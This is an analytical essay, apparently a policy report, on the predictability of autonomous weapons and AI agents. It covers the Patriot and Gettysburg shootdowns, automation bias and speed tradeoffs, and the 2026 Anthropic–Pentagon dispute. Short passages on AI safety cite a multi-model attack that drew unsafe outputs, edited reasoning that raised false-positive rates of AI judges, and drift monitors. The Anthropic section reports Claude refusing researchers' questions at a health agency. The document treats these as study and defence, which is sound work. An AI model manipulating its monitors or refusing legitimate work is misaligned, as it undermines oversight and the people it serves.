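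A system has **composability** if tests of its parts are a reliable guide to how the whole will perform. The paper shows how this can fail with the example of three agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound, but the plans may assume different timetables, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them. Errors can also seem more credible as one agent after another repeats them.

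**Supervisability** requires an operator who understands what the system is doing and has the time and authority to stop it. The paper explains why this assumption is less likely to hold for agents but does not assess remedies, because that would require experiments with people. Operators may misunderstand any autonomous weapon, whether or not it uses a language model.

For the other three groups, the paper recommends replacing broad claims, such as "the agent is reliable", with narrower ones that testers can support. A team would define a limited role for the agent and check the whole sequence of its actions, since a sensible final answer can hide an unsafe step. A separate program would block specified actions, such as tool calls that lack the required approval. This is promising because it does not require predicting everything the agent might try. But it protects only against actions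 that someone can write down as a rule, which excludes misreading the commander's intent.

To deal with instability, testers would run the agent repeatedly from the same starting memory and measure how much its behaviour varies. A monitor would then compare the agent's behaviour in service with that baseline. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline may respond faster to sudden changes, but it can miss slow deterioration because the baseline shifts along with the agent. The paper therefore suggests adding a fixed reference, such as a frozen copy of the approved agent, with its original memory, that periodically receives a sample of the same live inputs. If the two behave differently, the fielded agent has changed. A person still has to examine the difference to decide which one is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something true about the enemy.

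Agents that work as a group would need to be tested as a group. Testers could introduce known errors where one agent hands work to another, then see how far the errors spread. Adding or replacing an agent would mean reviewing the whole group's approval again. The paper also recommends using models from different suppliers, because agents built on the same model may fail together.

The researchers base their central argument on how agents are built. They acknowledge that they did not test it on a working system and that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. Many of the remedies come from recent research that nobody has validated in command and control.

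The paper cites measurements by other researchers. In one experiment, a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Another study found that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A third found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rates of AI models judging its work by up to 90%.

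These results support the warnings about combining models, relying on single runs and trusting an untested monitor. None comes from a military command system, so they cannot show how often such failures would occur in one. The memory problem is easier to address without knowing that rate. If an agent's map shows no civilians in a valley, the commander needs to see whether a sensor covered the valley, when it did, and whether the agent filled in anything the sensor did not observe.

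## Whether operators form accurate expectations

A system may be predictable to its engineers, who know when it is likely to make mistakes, while its operators expect none. The best-documented examples come from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades. After some of these crews shot down friendly aircraft, official inquiries examined what the crews had believed about their equipment.

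### Calibrated trust

Users have calibrated trust when they rely on a system as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. Suppose an air-defence system raises 600 alarms, 500 over open desert and 100 near a friendly air base. It is right 98% of the time over the desert and 50% of the time near the base, or 90% overall. An operator who expects it to be right 90% of the time everywhere trusts it slightly too little over the desert and far too much near the base. An operator who knows both rates can concentrate on the 100 alarms near the base, which include 50 of the 60 false ones.

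Trainers can measure the difference by asking operators how likely each alarm is to be real. They count a real alarm as 1 and a false one as 0, then average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. This average is called the Brier score, and a lower score means better predictions. The first operator would score 0.09 and the second about 0.058, even though both are right on average.

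*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the U.S. Army's efforts to fit the Patriot air-defence system to its operators. Hawley, an Army psychologist, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias stop monitoring the system properly and accept whatever it recommends. The opposite error is unwarranted distrust, in which people reject or restrict a system that would have performed well. In a mass missile attack, for example, operators who insist on checking every target may let missiles through.

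A single bad decision does not prove either bias. A crew that approves a false alarm may have had good reason to trust a system that is right 999 times out of 1,000. If a weapon needs no approval to fire, its user's trust matters earlier, in decisions such as where to activate it and for how long.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot launches missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor. The Army first used the automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how apparent success in that war led to complacency and unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

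On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The object was a British Tornado jet descending towards its base. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains that the Patriot's computer identified missiles partly by how they flew. The descending jet met the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide.

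The battery also sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had no wider picture of the airspace. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

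The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley's 2007 review gives less than 10 seconds. Neither explains the difference. The Ministry of Defence said the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

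After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted another check before each launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order allowed the system to fire.

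Hawley says there was no ballistic missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The Patriot's interceptor used its own seeker to find a target and hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the public summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified it. Hawley studied the case for the Army, but outsiders cannot check his account against the board's report because it is classified.

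The standby rule was meant to give people more control, but it also changed the effect of a familiar order. The director could have predicted the launch if he had known which mode the batteries were in and what "ready" would do in that mode.

### Why the crews expected too much

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that developers did not fully fix the problem and the information did not reach operators' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had also weakened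 officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

Hawley therefore warns against blaming the crews too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. If a crew expects no misclassifications because its instructors never mentioned any, the error began with the instructors.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose the system detected all nine missiles but also misclassified one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its alarms would be real. If it misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms, and 69% of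 its alarms would be real. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, even a low error rate could make most alarms false, as it could for a munition on a road busy with civilian vehicles.

The Patriot's record also differed by type of threat. According to Hawley's figures, U.S. units carried out 11 engagements. In ten, the system classified the target as a ballistic missile, and it was right nine times. In the other, it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but success against ballistic missiles gave crews little reason to trust the system's other classifications.

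After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. The distrust behind it may have been warranted, since two of the 11 engagements had hit friendly aircraft. But the restriction applied to every kind of threat, including ballistic missiles, against which the Patriot had performed well.

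### The USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. The captain decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement, but his decision depended on what he and his crew believed about the ship's automated systems.

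The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's IFF system and Link 16, a data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed and had labelled the two jets "unknown". The investigators blamed, among other things, "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The War Zone adds that the people on watch did not know IFF had failed.

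A missing IFF reply is strong evidence of a threat only if the system works. Suppose that missiles never reply and that, before the IFF check, a suspicious track is 20 times more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. If the system gets no reply from only 1% of friendly aircraft, a missing reply changes the odds of a missile from 1 to 20 to 5 to 1, an 83% chance. If a faulty system gets no reply from 30% of friendly aircraft, the chance is only about 14%. The screen would look the same in both cases, so a crew that did not know about the fault would be far too confident that the track was a missile.

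Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's information and failing to notice warning signs or voice concerns. They blamed the captain most, because the available information as a whole did not justify firing. Automation bias is a reasonable but incomplete explanation. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training among the causes.

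A shootdown over Kuwait in March 2026 may not have involved automation. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* cites Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the jets as friendly-fire losses. But Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays an unconfirmed Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles. If that report is correct, the case provides little evidence about ground crews and their automated systems.

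### What a survey experiment can add

Researchers can measure how often operators catch a system's mistakes by running experiments, in which they know the right answer each time and can vary the advice people receive. Inquiries cannot establish this rate because they mostly examine engagements that ended badly.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

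This suggests that a short introduction to AI could lead operators to trust it more without helping them judge when to trust it. But the researchers measured people's knowledge and did not assign some of them to a course. People who know more about AI may differ in other ways, so the results do not establish what training would do.

The task also differs from air defence in ways that could change the results. Participants were members of the public, and their mistakes killed no one. They could form their own view of the aircraft before seeing the advice, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait had little to go on except the system's symbol and a missing IFF reply. Real operators may also keep watch for hours without incident before an alarm. Danger could make them more likely to accept it, and fear of killing a colleague could make them less likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence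 that reliance varies with what people know than of how often a trained crew would accept a false alarm.

### Which remedies improve prediction

After 2003 the Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like the two shootdowns in training, and taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. These changes addressed the right problem, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The training may have prepared crews only for failures like those of 2003.

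An earlier test of upgraded Patriot software produced similar mistakes, which Hawley found far too frequent. The test showed that software improvements and a new command arrangement were not enough by themselves. It did not fairly test better training, because the unit had completed its training events without meeting the performance goals.

Training on failures can also teach the wrong expectations. If half the alarms in an exercise are false but only one in 20 is false in the field, crews may learn to hesitate too often. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling crews how common false alarms are in each setting and by including long runs of real alarms. Hawley adds that users need "tough cases" and enough time to develop expertise, but Patriot operators often leave their positions before they become proficient. This turnover is also an obstacle to Wood's proposal for handlers.

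Displays could help by showing how certain a classification is and what it depends on. In the Tornado case, a label such as "matches a broad missile profile; no reply on one IFF mode; other codes not loaded" would have given the operators more information than a missile symbol. A percentage would help less if it came from tests in different conditions. The equipment's condition matters too. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure, and that crews check IFF with a control authority after take-off. Both measures would expose faults that people might otherwise miss, but the inquiry did not measure whether operators would then make better predictions.

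Practising where they will operate can correct expectations that crews formed elsewhere. The Patriot crew needed to practise with Iraqi threats and returning coalition aircraft in the same airspace, and the Gettysburg's crew needed more time with the carrier's jets. Investigators in both cases identified inadequate training as a contributing cause. Their findings are a good reason to improve training, but more practice might not have prevented either shootdown, because faulty equipment and poor communication also contributed.

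Incident reporting is useful because each crew sees too few cases to learn about rare errors. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is false, and each of 60 crews sees 20 alarms. About 98% of the crews will never see a false alarm and could honestly report that the system is always right. But among all 1,200 alarms, there is a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. If the crew that sees one reports it, every other crew can learn from it.

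Reports can only have this effect if they reach the operators. The Patriot's test results did not, and information about the Gettysburg's faulty systems did not travel properly up the chain of command. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. Officials told The War Zone that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system and had introduced 15 training initiatives. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands, according to Air Force Times. This is fairly strong evidence that investigations find faults, but it does not show that crews now judge their systems more accurately.

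To find out whether operators form accurate expectations, testers would have to measure operators' predictions as well as the weapon's performance. Hawley criticises tests that rely mainly on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system's functions "don't know what they don't know". Testers could instead give crews staged alarms, ask what they expect the system to do and why, and compare their answers with what the system does. For an autonomous munition, users would make their predictions before launch, including what else in the area it might strike.

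A fair comparison would need many crews. Suppose crews with existing training approve 40% of staged false alarms, and a new course halves this to 20%. With one false alarm per crew, testers would need about 80 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. That total of 160 crews exceeds the roughly 60 Patriot fire units that the United States and its allies deployed in 2003. Testers could use fewer crews by staging several false alarms for each, but after the first one a crew would expect another.

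## What speed gains and what it costs

Knowing when a weapon is likely to be wrong helps an operator during an attack only if there is time to act on it. Armed forces give weapons autonomy partly because time is often short. A few seconds of human checking can prevent a wrong engagement, but it can also leave too little time to stop an incoming missile.

### The case for acting without a human check

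Missile defence gives armed forces a strong reason to leave people out of the final decision. Boulanin and colleagues found that existing autonomous weapons typically strike only predefined kinds of object, in situations where people would be too slow to identify and fire at a target. One example is the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), which defends military bases. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a record of an expert meeting, lists fast reaction among the main reasons for its development.

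Trophy, a system that protects tanks, has even less time. Its radar detects an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, a computer works out whether the grenade will hit the vehicle, and if so the system fires small metal balls at it. A grenade travelling at 200 metres a second covers 100 metres in half a second. Nobody could approve the shot in that time, so the crew instead decides whether to switch Trophy on.

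A massed attack can overwhelm an operator who could handle a single missile. Suppose 20 missiles come into range over one minute, and she needs five seconds to check each. She can check 12, and the system must either fire at the other eight unchecked or let them through. She could instead approve the whole group at once, but she would then be judging whether an attack was under way rather than checking each target, and her approval would also cover an airliner that had strayed into the group.

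Jamming creates a different problem because it cuts the link a person needs to carry out checks. If the weapon has to stop whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a transmitter. The attacker may instead have to send a crewed aircraft within reach of the enemy's air defences, so requiring a human check can put the attacker's own people at risk. Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces might even see using an autonomous weapon as an ethical obligation for this reason.

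### How much time a missile leaves

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 17 seconds if it flies at 900 metres a second.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding, because their interceptor has to fly out to meet the missile. Let *D* be the distance at which the radar detects the missile, *v* the missile's speed, *d* the distance from the ship at which the crew want to hit it, and *u* the interceptor's average speed. The time between detection and the last useful moment to launch is

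*t* = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *d* / *u*.

To hit the missile 2 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 600 metres a second, the crew must launch within 40 seconds against the slower missile and within 11 against the faster one. The radar and computer take part of that time, assumed to be four seconds in the table, to track and classify the object.

| Time available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
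|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact on the ship | 50 seconds | 17 seconds |
| From detection to the last useful launch | 40 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Left for people after tracking and classification | 36 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Left for people if they want time for a second shot | 28 seconds | None |

For the last row, the crew need two seconds to see whether the first interceptor has missed, plus enough time for a second to reach the missile. Against the faster missile, they would have to launch the first interceptor when the missile was 17 kilometres away, before the radar had detected it. So even if nobody checks anything, they either get one attempt or must fire two interceptors together.

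A crew with 36 seconds may be able to watch the object's flight path and call it on the radio, but with seven seconds they can do little more than accept or reject the computer's label. They also have to be alert when that time starts. Boulanin and colleagues quote a commander of Patriot batteries who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Militaries can also gain time without removing the check. Another 5 kilometres of detection range, perhaps from a radar on an aircraft, would add about 17 seconds against the slower missile and six against the faster one. People can also make some of the judgement beforehand. According to the ICRC's record, C-RAM's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to set the zones in which the system will fire. The commander decides when to activate the system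 and can switch it off.

### What goes wrong faster

A person who has no time to check a target also has little time to notice a mistake. Suppose a group of munitions strikes every four seconds, and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the group. It will strike about five more times in those 20 seconds. If it struck once a minute, the supervisor could usually stop it before the next strike.

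Participants at the ICRC's meeting asked whether such fast systems left time for anyone to intervene. A speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods, and that nobody had reported a collateral-damage incident in 11 years. Operating for limited periods gives the system fewer chances to make a mistake, but does not show that a supervisor could stop one. The lack of reported incidents is encouraging, but calculating an error rate would require the number of times C-RAM had fired near civilians.

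The additional strikes may all repeat one error, because a frozen model doesn't change after a mistaken strike on a bus, whereas a soldier would hesitate before striking another.

The victims may be on the weapon's own side, as when Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Participants at the ICRC's meeting heard that Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, was almost 90% effective but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. Its success rate against rockets doesn't show how often it makes that mistake.

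False alarms also use up ammunition. A three-second burst from a Phalanx gun uses 225 of the 1,550 rounds in its magazine, so three false alarms would use almost half of them. An enemy who knows what sets off the gun can send cheap decoys before the real missile.

Speed can also turn an incident into a battle before anyone with authority knows about it. Suppose two armies on a tense border have guns that automatically return fire within ten seconds. If each headquarters needs five minutes to find out what has happened and call the other, the guns will have fired about 30 salvos by then. Boulanin and colleagues argue that people can understand the political context and consider how an adversary may interpret their actions. An officer may therefore ignore a stray shell, but an automatic gun can only follow what its users decided before the crisis. Purely defensive systems are a partial exception,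 because a government is under less pressure to retaliate if its ship shoots down a missile and nobody dies.

### Why commanders want predictability too

Commanders have their own reasons to want predictable weapons, even where the law would allow less predictable ones. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some military experts at the UN talks said armed forces saw no use for a weapon that its users had no way to control. Armies have generally used new technology to gain more control over force.

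Predictability matters largely because forces have to coordinate. Pilots who know where a base's guns will fire can fly around those zones, but this protects them only if the guns keep to the zones. Timing matters too. Suppose aircraft will cross a valley at 14:00 and need its radar destroyed by 13:55. A munition that will probably find the radar sometime during a two-hour search is of limited use, even if it reacts within a second of finding it. Planners might prefer a slower weapon that they can set to hit a known place at a known time.

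A commander also has to decide which ammunition to hold back and what to leave standing. A weapon that attacks the first truck it recognises may have nothing left to fire when a missile launcher arrives, and it may destroy a bridge that her own troops need the next day. In both cases the weapon would be reliable but would undermine her plan.

An enemy can exploit a weapon whose behaviour is easy to foresee, so commanders want one that only they can predict. They can partly achieve this by keeping the zones, timings and target profiles secret, though opponents will learn from each strike.

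### Whether a human check pays

A hypothetical example shows how a planner might weigh the benefits of speed against its harms. A defensive system detects 1,000 objects, or contacts, some of which are threats and the rest harmless. A human check prevents some wrong engagements, but the delay lets more threats through.

| Per 1,000 contacts | Wrong engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 20 | 50 |
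| Human check | 5 | 150 |

Let *k* be how many times as bad a wrong engagement is as a missed threat. The total harm is 20*k* + 50 without the check and 5*k* + 150 with it. The two are equal when 15*k* = 100, so judged by total harm alone, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong engagement is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a missed threat.

The threshold is less precise than it looks because it depends on error rates that planners seldom know. Suppose testers obtained the figures from 1,000 independent contacts under each arrangement. The check prevented 15 wrong engagements in the test, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 5 to 25 because of chance alone. Even if the figure of 100 extra missed threats is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

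The mix of contacts matters even more. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 contacts were threats. Without a check, the system then engages 4% of the harmless contacts and misses 10% of the threats, compared with 1% and 30% with a check. The next table keeps those rates and changes only the number of threats.

| Threats per 1,000 contacts | Wrong engagements prevented | Extra threats missed | The check pays if *k* is above |
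|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.5 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 15 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 900 | 3 | 180 | 60 |

When few threats are present, the check is worth making even if a wrong engagement is only half as bad as a missed threat. In a massed attack, it may not be worth making even if a wrong engagement is 50 times as bad. A planner who applies the threshold from one situation to another could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, and often nobody knows the mix of threats and non-threats until afterwards.

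The effect of the check is also uncertain, because it depends on the people doing it. Boulanin and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down a commercial airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988, as an example of operators trusting a system too little. A check by such operators can cause additional wrong engagements.

### Why the law does not leave the choice to this sum

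Under this comparison, a commander may accept wrong engagements in order to stop more threats. IHL does not allow this when those engagements are strikes on civilians. The principle of distinction forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever the military benefit, so a commander who expects a weapon to keep selecting civilian vehicles can't justify using it by the number of missiles it stops.

Proportionality requires attackers to weigh each attack separately, and an average over 1,000 contacts can conceal one attack beside a school. The commander also chooses *k* in the sum, and she may well value her own crew's lives above those of strangers.

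The time available affects which precautions IHL requires, because attackers have to take only feasible ones. A 30-second check is not feasible against a missile that arrives in 17 seconds. But the duty also covers planning, so a commander who had an hour to find out which airliners were due cannot excuse a mistake by pointing to the last 17 seconds.

Comparing the possible losses from each option is more useful where no civilians are at risk. If the worst likely error of a ship's gun is to waste rounds on a flock of birds, the choice is mostly a military one, and this comparison is a reasonable way to make it.

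### Defence at sea and attack in a town

The case for skipping the check is strongest when a ship is under missile attack on the open sea. The enemy chooses when to attack, and waiting may lead to the loss of the ship and its crew. Few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 900 metres a second. An incoming missile is also military by nature, so its status is unlikely to change during the engagement.

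An attack on vehicles in a town differs in almost every way. The attacker chooses the moment and can usually postpone it. Missing a truck generally means losing an opportunity that may come again in an hour. Most of the contacts are civilian, as in the first row of the table above, and a vehicle's status can change when soldiers get out and a family gets in. Little is lost by taking a minute to check, and doing so could prevent a great deal of harm. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people need to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in all but the most static and predictable situations. They also want limits on how fast it operates.

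Both cases have exceptions. Ships often operate near air routes, where more of the contacts are harmless. A rocket launcher in a town may fire and drive off within two minutes, and its rockets may kill civilians too. A base in the town may also need C-RAM to stop incoming mortar shells. The need for speed therefore depends less on the terrain than on whether the user can wait. An army that uses defensive examples to justify autonomy in attack has to show that it has equally little time to strike its targets.

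### AI guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy. *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes how jamming cuts drones off from their operators and from satellite navigation. An operator can fly a drone to the target area, and if the link then fails, software can search for the target and identify it. In simpler cases, the software only finds a target again after the drone has lost it.

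One expert interviewed by UNN expects drones to need operators in the short and medium term. He warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Another expert, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman, explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

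Use is growing quickly all the same. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes in 2026, according to Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the country's defence technology accelerator. In their trials, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. A drone flying at an assumed 25 metres a second would cover the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. That would give an operator time for a quick look at the target, but only if the link was not jammed.

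The tenfold rise shows how much Ukraine uses the technology, but not how accurate it is. It partly reflects how many drones factories deliver, and "AI-guided" can include drones that only follow a vehicle their pilot has chosen. A good hit rate in the trials would show that the guidance can steer a drone into a moving vehicle, but users still wouldn't know how often the drone would choose the wrong one on a road with civilian traffic.

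Russia is moving in the same direction. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with autonomously guided drones. She also reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, though this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Analysts suspect that Russia is using recent daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If they are right, Russia is testing weapons on a populated battlefield, a practice Brazil's delegate did not want the UN text to encourage.

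### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The reliability of AI in weapons became the subject of a public dispute in the United States in 2026. U.S. defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked for terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

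Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. But he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) added that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. This argument is about general-purpose models like Claude, so it does not apply to a Phalanx gun, which does not use one.

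The department's main argument was about who decides how it uses AI. Hegseth required in a January memo that its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The court's order records that he told Anthropic its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

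Parnell's wording is ambiguous, because a commander who activates a weapon that then chooses its own targets is arguably involved. "Any lawful use" is also narrower than it sounds, since a department that applied the rules on attacks strictly might itself reject a weapon too unreliable for its effects to be foreseeable. The two sides could agree about a particular weapon and still disagree about who should decide. The department can fairly say that elected governments, not suppliers, answer for wars. Anthropic accepts that the department makes military decisions, but argues that some uses are beyond what its model can do safely, and it knows more than any buyer about how the model fails.

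After the talks broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute. The first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The appeals panel split two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic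 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that, in the Washington case, the department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found this fear reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would break its terms. The California order attributes what appear to be the same refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

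Anthropic was warning mainly about wrong engagements, and the department about something closer to missed threats. There is little public evidence for either concern. Amodei's statement gives no error rates, and refusals at a health agency are a poor guide to how a model built for national security users would behave in combat. Trials that counted both kinds of failure could have narrowed the disagreement. Amodei says the department did not accept his offer of joint research on reliability, though even good results would not have settled who decides when a model is reliable enough.
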